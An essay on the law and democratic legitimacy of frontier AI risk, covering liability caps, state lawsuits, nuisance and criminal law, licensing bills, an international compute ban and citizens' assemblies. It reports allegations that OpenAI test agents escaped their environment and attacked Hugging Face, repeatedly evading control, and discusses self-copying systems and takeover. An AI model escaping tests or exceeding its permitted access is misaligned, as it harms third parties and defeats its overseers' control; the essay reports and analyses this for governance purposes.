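Congress has already dealt with an industry that could do more damage than it could pay for. In 1957 US government scientists estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage to property. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from lawsuits. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, required operators to have insurance, added up to $500 million from the government, and capped liability for an accident at the sum of the two, which was 8% of the estimated property damage in the worst case.

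Congress has renewed the Act several times. Each large reactor now needs about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident caused more damage than that, all the operators would have to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. People who lived near two planned power stations in the Carolinas argued that the cap on liability was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1978. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap limits what victims can collect without limiting the harm.

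The Act is a fairly good example of public authorization. Elected representatives saw an estimate of the worst case, decided to let the industry proceed, and set conditions they could later change. Operators also needed a licence for each reactor. The neighbours in the Carolinas didn't consent, and they had a reasonable complaint about the cap, but they could identify the people who made the decision and vote against some of them.

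AI companies went ahead without any such bargain. The nonprofit Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a lawsuit described below, cites Anthropic's November filing with the stock market regulator, in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. When insurers were reluctant to insure reactors in 1957, the nuclear industry had to ask Congress for help, which gave Congress a chance to set terms.

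Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar deal, in which a federal body would certify companies that document their safety work well, and certified companies would have their liability capped. They also want AI companies to bear responsibility similar to that of nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm by third parties, such as thieves, if the operators' security was inadequate. The second idea seems better, because a cap would weaken the incentive to prevent disasters smaller than extinction, which are the only ones that liability can deter.

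### California and Florida sue OpenAI

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as the right to use a highway or to breathe clean air. The usual remedy is abatement, which means that a court orders the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to clean it up. Public officials bring most of these cases. A private person generally has to show a different kind of harm from everyone else's, which would be awkward in a case about extinction because it threatens everyone in the same way. (At least one private plaintiff has nevertheless included public nuisance in a federal suit against OpenAI, as Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes.)

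On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous, with safeguards deliberately removed, in an environment they could escape from. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were loose. He also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give his office details.

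Bonta relies on two California statutes. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and he alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by assuring people that its tests were secure. The other statute lets public officials sue to abate a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

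OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that don't follow instructions. His first point is a weak legal defense, because a court can find a whole industry careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

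The improvements are a better defence, because a court can't abate a nuisance that has already ended. OpenAI could also argue that its agents harmed a few organisations, not a right that everyone shares, and that those organisations might sue for themselves. Bonta answers that the testing continues and threatens any computer connected to the internet. He objects that the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from companies' unsafe experiments. His objection is close to the charge of illegitimacy, since he treats exposure to the danger as a wrong in itself.

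Bonta also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But his case doesn't depend on that warning, because he can prove that a cyberattack happened. He calls the attack foreseeable and blames it on poor safeguards, which fits a claim of carelessness much better than a claim that no amount of care would be enough. If he wins, OpenAI will probably have to test its models more safely rather than stop work on superintelligence.

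Florida had already sued on 1 June, becoming the first state to sue both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance. They allege that ChatGPT harms users in ways such as encouraging suicide, helping people plan violence and collecting children's data. The state wants penalties, damages and a court order against these practices in Florida, and it wants Altman held personally liable.

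Florida's lawyers quote Altman's 2015 remarks about AI wiping people out to argue that he and OpenAI knew of the danger, "yet they chose to release their product anyway". The argument is rhetorically effective, but it proves less than the state needs. Someone who thinks a future superintelligence might kill everyone hasn't admitted that today's chatbot will encourage a teenager to hurt herself. The allegation that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test a particular model is much more directly related to the harm.

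According to AInauten's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, Florida's case moved to a federal judge, and OpenAI was trying to keep it away from a state jury. In October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, with complaints that resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

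### When courts accept a nuisance claim

Lawyers have tried for decades to extend public nuisance from blocked roads and polluted rivers to whole industries. Courts have split over lead paint, opioids and climate change:

| Case | Court | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island v. paint makers | State supreme court, 2008 | Refused | The makers no longer controlled the paint, and the harm happened in private homes |
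| California counties and cities v. paint makers | State appeals court, 2017 | Accepted | The companies had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing the danger |
| Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson (opioids) | State supreme court, 2021 | Refused | Nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of a lawful product |
| San Francisco v. Walgreens (opioids) | Federal trial court, 2022 | Accepted | The pharmacies had filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks |
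| Connecticut and others v. power companies (climate) | US Supreme Court, 2011 | Refused | Congress had given the problem to a federal agency |
| Honolulu v. oil companies (climate) | State supreme court, 2023 | Allowed to proceed | The suit concerned deceptive marketing |

A company's knowledge of the danger helps a plaintiff, as it did against the paint makers in California. A company is in a better position if it only sold a lawful product that others later misused. By this standard, California's case against OpenAI is stronger than Florida's, because OpenAI's agents were running on the company's own computers under its control. Florida's claim is more like Oklahoma's, since it concerns ChatGPT, a product that customers use at home. Bonta has also sued in the state where the paint makers lost and eventually settled for $305 million.

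The climate cases show how Congress could end such suits. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had replaced federal nuisance law for greenhouse gases, whether or not the agency in charge had limited them. Bonta is suing under state law, which Congress would have to override more clearly. The bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden some state laws, so a weak federal statute might leave the public with less protection than the courts now provide.

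In all of these cases, the harm had already happened. Children had lead in their blood, and people had died of overdoses. Courts can sometimes act sooner. In the nineteenth century, some held that keeping a large store of gunpowder among houses was a public nuisance even if it hadn't exploded. A frontier developer with a dangerous model resembles the owner of the gunpowder, although the dangers of gunpowder were better understood than those of the model.

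### Reckless endangerment

The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have copied in part, makes reckless endangerment a misdemeanour. Section 211.2 applies to anyone who "recklessly engages in conduct which places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. Under section 2.02, a person acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so deviates grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation.

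A published estimate is good evidence that the speaker was aware of a risk, but it doesn't prove recklessness alone. Hubinger's post shows that he believed there was a danger and that his colleagues could easily have known it, but he doesn't decide what Anthropic trains, and he called the risk from existing models low. Amodei does make such decisions, but his 25% estimate wasn't specifically about deaths. Altman's well-known statements are from 2015. A prosecutor would need to show that someone with authority over a particular training run or release held the belief.

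Anthropic's risk reports might come closer to proving conscious disregard, because the chief executive approves them and they concern particular models. If he approved a report that put the chance of killing everyone at 5% and then went ahead, he would find it hard to deny that he had consciously disregarded the risk. The August report argued instead that a catastrophe was unlikely, which would help the defence unless a prosecutor could show that he didn't believe it. Staying silent wouldn't fully protect an executive either, since emails and colleagues' testimony can also prove what he knew.

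The risk also has to be substantial and unjustifiable. The Code sets no numerical threshold for either, and a jury would consider why the defendant took the risk as well as how large it was. An AI executive would cite reasons such as cures for disease, competition from China and the president's encouragement. Moral objections to these reasons don't automatically defeat them in a criminal trial, where the prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was unjustifiable. A defendant could also argue that a law-abiding person at a rival company was doing the same thing, though a jury might not be persuaded.

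Proving actual danger would be at least as difficult. The Code's version is fairly broad, since it covers conduct that "may place" another person in danger. It also presumes danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, whether or not he believed it was loaded, but it has no such presumption for training a model. A prosecutor would call experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and the defence would call experts who put it below 0.01%. With experts that far apart, at least one juror would very likely have a reasonable doubt.

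State laws are often narrower than the Code. Texas and Tennessee, which both host large AI data centres, require imminent danger, which would be as hard to prove here as under Anthropic's leaked bill. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, has no general crime of reckless endangerment, only specific ones such as endangering a child or firing a gun negligently.

No prosecutor seems to have charged anyone with endangering people by imposing a risk of human extinction. Such a charge would be difficult to prove, and judges interpret criminal laws narrowly because people should be able to tell in advance what is forbidden. It would be hard to say that an AI executive had fair warning when presidents and governors were welcoming his investments. American prosecutors usually charge large companies over deadly risks only after people have died. The utility PG&E pleaded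 guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after one of its power lines started a wildfire in California, and paid a fine of about $3.5 million.

Even if a prosecution succeeded, the Code limits the sentence for a misdemeanour to a year in jail, so an executive who had knowingly risked 8 billion lives would face less punishment than many burglars do. Creating a specific offence would make more sense than stretching reckless endangerment. Bengio thinks that some kinds of AI development should be criminal, and the bill from Sanders and Casar includes criminal penalties. A legislature could define exactly which training runs it forbids, so developers would know the rule before they started and prosecutors would not have to prove the probability of extinction in court.

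### Acting before the harm

The punitive damages Weil proposes might influence a developer before a catastrophe, but only if a smaller accident comes first and a court treats it as a warning. To prevent a fatal training run, somebody would have to obtain an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), enforce a criminal ban, or refuse the developer a licence.

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They seek an injunction to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Like Bonta, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but they challenge frontier development itself. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports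 that the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence.

This lawsuit comes closest to putting the charge of illegitimacy before a judge, but it faces serious obstacles. The Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property, and the prospect of extinction doesn't count as such a loss. The groups may be able to show that AI has already caused them one, as California allows organisations to do in some cases. They must then persuade the judge that building superintelligence is unlawful or unfair, although no statute mentions it. The executives' own warnings make the danger easier to argue, but an industry-wide freeze is a very broad order to seek from one trial judge, who can't bind developers in China.

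In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, partly because a speculative fear of future harm didn't give anyone the right to sue. Physicists at the collider's laboratory had studied the risk and published reasons for thinking the collider was safe. But at AI companies, some of the researchers who know the systems best say the systems are dangerous, so a judge would have less reason to dismiss the fear as fanciful.

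A more encouraging precedent for the nonprofits concerns a dump in Wilsonville, Illinois, where a company had buried toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine. Residents feared that the ground would sink and the chemicals would escape. In 1981 the state supreme court upheld an order to close the dump and remove the waste, although the disaster residents feared hadn't happened. The majority thought it highly probable that the dump would become a nuisance. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the standard was too strict. He wrote that the more severe the possible harm, the less likely it should have to be for a court to step in.

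Ryan's rule seems right, and it would matter a great deal for AI because a court could find that a 1% risk, though too low in Lliuya's case, is far too high when it threatens everyone alive. But Ryan was writing only for himself, and even under his rule, the people in danger would have to sue and prove their case against a company that holds most of the evidence.

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company can't operate a nuclear reactor until it satisfies a public body that the reactor is safe enough, so nearby residents don't have to prove that it will melt down. A licensing requirement would therefore stop work whose risk nobody can measure, even though an injunction against the same work would fail for lack of proof.

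## What would public authorization of frontier AI look like?

The state authorizes people to drive alone only after they pass a test that they don't mark themselves, and it can take away their licence if they drive dangerously. Altman asked for something similar in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Congress hasn't created that agency. Others have since proposed different ways for the public to permit or refuse frontier AI, and they disagree about who should decide and what developers should need permission for.

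An agency could require permission before a company trains a model, before its staff use the model internally, or before customers get it. Drug regulators concentrate on the last step, but unlike a drug, which does nothing until somebody takes it, a model can cause harm before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Permission to release a model is also hard to withdraw if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

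### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Developers can now go ahead unless somebody stops them, but under the ban they would have to wait for public agreement even if nobody objected.

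The Statement doesn't define buy-in, which could mean several things. A favourable opinion poll is the weakest evidence of it, because people can answer without thinking hard and the wording of the question can change the result. A law is better evidence, because legislators must vote publicly for a specific text and their successors can repeal it. A referendum is more direct, but it includes only the citizens of the country that holds it, and it isn't clear that a majority could accept this danger on behalf of a minority.

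Any method of public authorization should meet three conditions before it counts as permission. Voters would have to hear how likely a catastrophe is and who made the estimate. A "no" would have to stop the project. People would also need a chance to change their minds, which is difficult because withdrawing permission would not stop a superintelligence that had escaped control. The public could give permission in stages, allowing one training run and looking at the result before deciding on the next. This would let people reconsider in the early stages, but the last stage might still be irreversible.

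The ban could become permanent if scientists never agree, and their estimates of the risk run from under 0.01% to 99.9%. But a broad consensus needn't be unanimous, and governments have assessed scientific opinion before. In 1988 they set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to assess what researchers know about the climate, and Bengio already leads an international report on AI safety. A similar panel could judge whether the Statement's first condition had been met, but not the second.

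### How a worldwide ban might work

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe how governments could carry out such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing used to train AI. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. These limits are strict enough to rule out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

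Neither country would trust the other to stop, so the plan depends on verification. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could find and monitor. Under the plan, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at realistic speeds, would take several years to perform 10^24 operations.

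Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. The researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in just over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. The coalition would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. The researchers admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

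The plan may already be slightly out of date. It mainly controls training. The researchers say that once an AI system can do much of the work of AI development, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would be more invasive. Anthropic has disclosed that it met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so governments might need those controls from the start.

The agreement also gives the public less of a role than the Statement does. Its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success in alignment research and an established consensus that the methods work, but not a public vote. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. About a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries, and the Chinese public can't vote its leaders out. The public's limited role would matter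 much more when the council decided to lift the ban than while the ban lasts, because starting a dangerous project takes more authority than forbidding one.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 23 September 2026 Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban any system that beats human performance at most cognitive tasks, or that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. Developers would also have to stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that many operations, so the pause would cover essentially every frontier developer.

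After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. This comes closer than any other American proposal to Russell's idea of regulating AI like medicines. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline Sanders and Casar published three weeks earlier, also proposed monitoring models at every stage, which might catch dangerous internal use. They wanted prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who broke the ban, and what they called the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

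The definitions need work. The outline covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. On the day the sponsors published it, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the outline would have banned a product already on sale. The later wording is narrower because it requires a system to beat people at most tasks. But the bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive humans, which today's chatbots have.

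Another weakness is that the pause ends only when the department is ready. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A president who disliked the AI law could leave posts empty and prolong the pause, or fill them quickly with people who would write weak rules.

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled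 Congress. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Trump opposed regulating AI for safety and in September called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax.

According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. This is the strongest practical objection to the bill. The four researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The sponsors reply that the bill would direct the new department to pursue agreements banning superintelligence everywhere. A pause would show China that the United States was serious, but it would also give up something American negotiators could have traded for a Chinese pause. A safer bill would let the pause continue past the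 first few months only if China joined, although this would weaken the ban.

The main rival bills would require less than a licence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal supported licensing in a 2023 outline, but the bill they were pressing Congress to vote on in September 2026 would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. That bill would not require companies to get permission first, and a shutdown order would be of little use against a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

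Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger proposal, which would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Making developers supply the proof is an improvement on Anthropic's leaked bill. But they might be free to go ahead until an official objected, whereas a licence would require them to wait for an answer.

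Sanders had tried a different approach in March, with a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. Gizmodo reports that the halt would last until Congress passed laws requiring, among other things, government approval of AI systems before release. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) includes the condition that Americans must be able to approve or reject data centres in their own communities. This would give residents a direct say only over local construction, so a town that rejected a data centre would still be exposed to the risks of AI systems trained elsewhere.

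### Asking people directly

In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore says she would begin with the public rather than Congress. Ideally, she would hold citizens' assemblies in as many countries as possible, with referenda where feasible, and then a global assembly. (A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who hear from experts and discuss a question before making recommendations.) She fears there isn't time for this plan, so she suggests starting with a faster process.

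First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating. Finally, the assemblies could amend or replace anything the earlier stages produced.

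Landemore acknowledges that the people who answered might not be representative and that the models might distort what they said. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. As a remedy, she proposes having several models debate the draft, so that there is a record of their disagreements, and letting human assemblies correct it later.

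Landemore also points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations kept those documents and corrected the exclusion. That is a good reply for most of what an AI constitution would contain, but not for permission to risk extinction, because there might be no later generation to make the correction. The companies would also be running the consultation about their own conduct, which is a conflict of interest even if they behave well. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI aren't available in mainland China, so Chinese companies would have to ask the questions there, and their government might not allow it. If a country refuses to take part, Landemore proposes excluding it from joint safety research and favourable chip deals, which might work on a small country but probably not on China.

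AI companies and public bodies have already tried consultation on a smaller scale:

| Consultation | Size and selection | Main finding | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population | More emphasis on impartiality and accessibility than in Anthropic's own principles | Anthropic trained a test model on the results and later gave Claude one of the principles, on disability rights |
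| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 people chosen by lottery | Citizens should have a central role in governing AI | Advice only, timed for the Bletchley summit |
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | More than 1,000 people in several countries, sampled to be representative | Chatbots may use past conversations if users know about it | Advice to Meta |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lottery | A set of messages about the EU's future AI policy | Advice to politicians |

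In the largest exercise, which took place over a single week in 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for. Landemore regards it as proof that a global consultation is technically possible. But the participants were volunteers who already used Claude, and Anthropic still wrote Claude's next constitution with a small internal team and a handful of outside experts. Landemore also advised an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to design ways of gathering public input, and says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported.

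People in these exercises mostly discussed how AI should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* announced two pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic, one on which risks to test for and the other on what models should do when values conflict. Both topics are sensible, but neither covers Lovely's question of whether to build the technology at all.

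Assemblies on other subjects have had more influence when a government promised in advance to act on the result. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen to reflect the population recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a May 2018 referendum, 19 months after the assembly first met. In France, though, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass nearly all of them on unchanged, but the government and parliament weakened many. Neither assembly authorized anything by itself. Irish voters authorized the change to abortion law through the referendum, which was binding under the constitution.

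Nineteen months is a long time if Christiano is right that there is a 4% chance of losing control within one month. Landemore's fast first stage, a quick survey, is meant to solve this problem, but it can't bind a developer. A government could instead stop the most dangerous training while an assembly worked, just as a court can freeze a disputed bank account until it decides who owns the money.

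Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values, but badly suited to working out why an AI system has malfunctioned, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, Xiyue would have officials act within limits that an assembly had set beforehand, and an assembly could later review whether they had acted legitimately.

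A public body already sets the acceptable risk for nuclear reactors, but this is harder for AI because experts disagree so much about the size of the risk. If an assembly allowed a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and left the measurement to developers, the developers would in effect decide whether to proceed. The assembly would also have to say who makes the estimate and what happens when experts disagree. A simple rule would bar the developer from proceeding until independent reviewers are satisfied that the risk is under the limit.

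### Governments as developers

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (written in 2024, released in 2025), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes starting with licensing in each country. Companies would first tell the government about a planned frontier training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before starting, as some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches do. Regulators could also decide whether to authorize a release. A company that refused to take part wouldn't be allowed to accumulate the chips it needed.

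An international agency would check that countries applied these rules, and countries that didn't would lose access to advanced chips. The threat is credible because many of the steps in making these chips each have only one to three capable companies worldwide. By comparison, each type of equipment under nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers.

Belfield's most ambitious proposal is for the United States and its allies to train frontier models together, in partnership with companies. He thinks a joint project could be safer, more legitimate and harder to misuse than one run by big technology companies or by a single country. The partnership would start with a pilot project, absorb the remaining projects as it grew, and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

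The partnership would answer to elected governments, which is a large improvement on answering to investors. But even if it included all of NATO plus Japan, South Korea and Australia, it would represent only about one in seven of the people at risk. China might also see it as an attempt to win the race, and speed up its own work in response. Belfield replies that countries built the international system for nuclear energy gradually, and that agreements with adversaries can follow. He also says that building these institutions may take years or decades, which fits badly with the timelines developers now give.

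Governments that build AI would also have trouble regulating it. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics thought that promoting the industry made the commission too lenient in regulating it, and Congress split it up. A joint AI project would need a licensing body that the project's managers couldn't overrule, preferably one that included countries outside the alliance.

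### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who decides | On what question | By what threshold | Before which step | Power to revoke | Across which borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not specified | Whether to lift a ban on superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Development | Not specified | Not specified |
| US–China agreement | A council led by both governments | Which training and research to allow | Ban above 10^24 operations, approval above 10^22 | Training and research | Inspections, then sanctions or stronger measures | Worldwide if possible |
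| Sanders and Casar bill | Congress, then a new department | Who may build and release advanced AI | Permanent ban on superintelligence, safety rules for other systems | Development and release | Removal of dangerous abilities, criminal penalties | United States, while seeking treaties |
| Senate draft | Commerce secretary | Whether a developer takes enough care | Reasonable steps to prevent harm | Mainly release | Blocking unsafe models | United States |
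| Landemore's consultation | The public, then assemblies | What AI is for and what it must never do | Broad agreement, with referenda where possible | None in particular | Later assemblies can rewrite the text | Worldwide |
| Allied partnership | Governments and companies jointly | How to develop frontier AI | Regulators' approval | Training and release | Control of the chips | The alliance, then adversaries |

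None of these proposals includes a maximum chance of catastrophe that the public should accept, although regulators have set such limits for reactors and airliners. The thresholds now in use measure the size of a training run, which is only a rough guide to its danger. Landemore's plan, which gives ordinary people the largest role, would produce a document that no court could enforce.

The proposals would work better together. An assembly could recommend a limit on the risk, a legislature could put it into law, and a licensing body could apply it to each training run, with inspections to reassure other countries. A temporary ban would have to come first, since the rest would take years. Congress could pass one by an ordinary vote and require a national assembly and broad scientific agreement before anyone lifted it. But one Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the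 ban without meeting either condition.

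## Could a vote authorize a risk of extinction?

Suppose governments ask the public whether developers may build superintelligence, everyone hears the evidence, the votes are counted accurately, and 60% vote yes. The developers would then have an answer from people they endanger, but whether it made the risk legitimate would depend first on who was allowed to vote.

### Who gets a vote?

If only Americans voted, nearly everyone at risk would have no say. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 presidential election. With the same turnout, a majority of about 78 million people, or 1% of the world's population, could decide the vote.

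The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". In a Neal Stephenson novel they use as an illustration, a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. This benefits some countries but gives others worse storms. Even if Americans had fully supported the project, the principle would still give people in the countries with worse storms a say. They have no say in the novel, so their governments respond by sending spies and, in one case, soldiers.

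Taken literally, the principle would make the right electorate depend on the result of the vote. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that nobody can tell whom a decision affects until somebody has made it. Suppose Americans vote on releasing a dangerous model. If they say yes, people in Malawi are in danger and should have had a vote. If they say no, little may change in Malawi, and its people perhaps had no claim to one.

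Goodin's solution is to include in the electorate everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. He accepts that this means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that is impossible in practice, he suggests that international law could compensate outsiders instead, but compensation wouldn't help anyone after extinction.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* grants that Goodin's reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but objects that a principle that includes everyone can't be used to draw the boundaries it was meant to draw. This objection is serious for a decision about a school budget, but it hardly matters for extinction, which would affect everyone on any reading of "affected".

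Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues against the view that a country's citizens are a people with a shared history and that democracy just means they make their own decisions. On that view, Goodin says, nobody could have demanded votes for women or Aboriginal Australians in the name of democracy. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin adds that national electorates made sense while people mostly affected their neighbours, but make less sense now. A superintelligence that escaped control in California would be as dangerous to Malawi as to Nevada.

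A worldwide vote of adults would still leave out about 2.4 billion children. If 60% of the other 5.6 billion people voted yes, they would make up only 42% of the people at risk. Parents could cast extra votes for their children, as some philosophers propose. Goodin has a hunch that grandparents would be more disinterested, but on this question they probably wouldn't be, because old people have fewer years left to lose and would gain the most from a quick cure for ageing.

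Future people can't vote, and few voters can be expected to care much about their hundreds of descendants three centuries from now. Goodin concludes that the interests of future people limit what today's majorities may do, and he suggests a public commissioner to defend those interests. *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman 2022) describes a bolder idea from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in which "guardian angels" vote on future people's behalf. With one angel for each of the 10^16 people who Bostrom thinks could still live on Earth, the angels would outnumber living voters by more than a million to one.

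Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that the principle requires giving future people a say, because he thinks present decisions can't affect distant generations in the relevant sense. If he is right, extinction may still be a terrible loss, but a vote to risk it would not be illegitimate merely because the unborn had no part in it.

### What may a majority do?

If all 8 billion people voted, with parents voting for their children, a 60% yes would still leave 3.2 billion who refused. Goodin argues that democracy itself limits what the majority can do to them, because any reason for counting votes is also a reason not to let a majority vote for genocide. He draws a related limit from John Stuart Mill, who thought that respect for people's choices gives no reason to respect a choice to give up all future choices, such as selling oneself into slavery. Voting to risk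 a permanent loss of human control is close to Mill's case, although the voters might keep their freedom.

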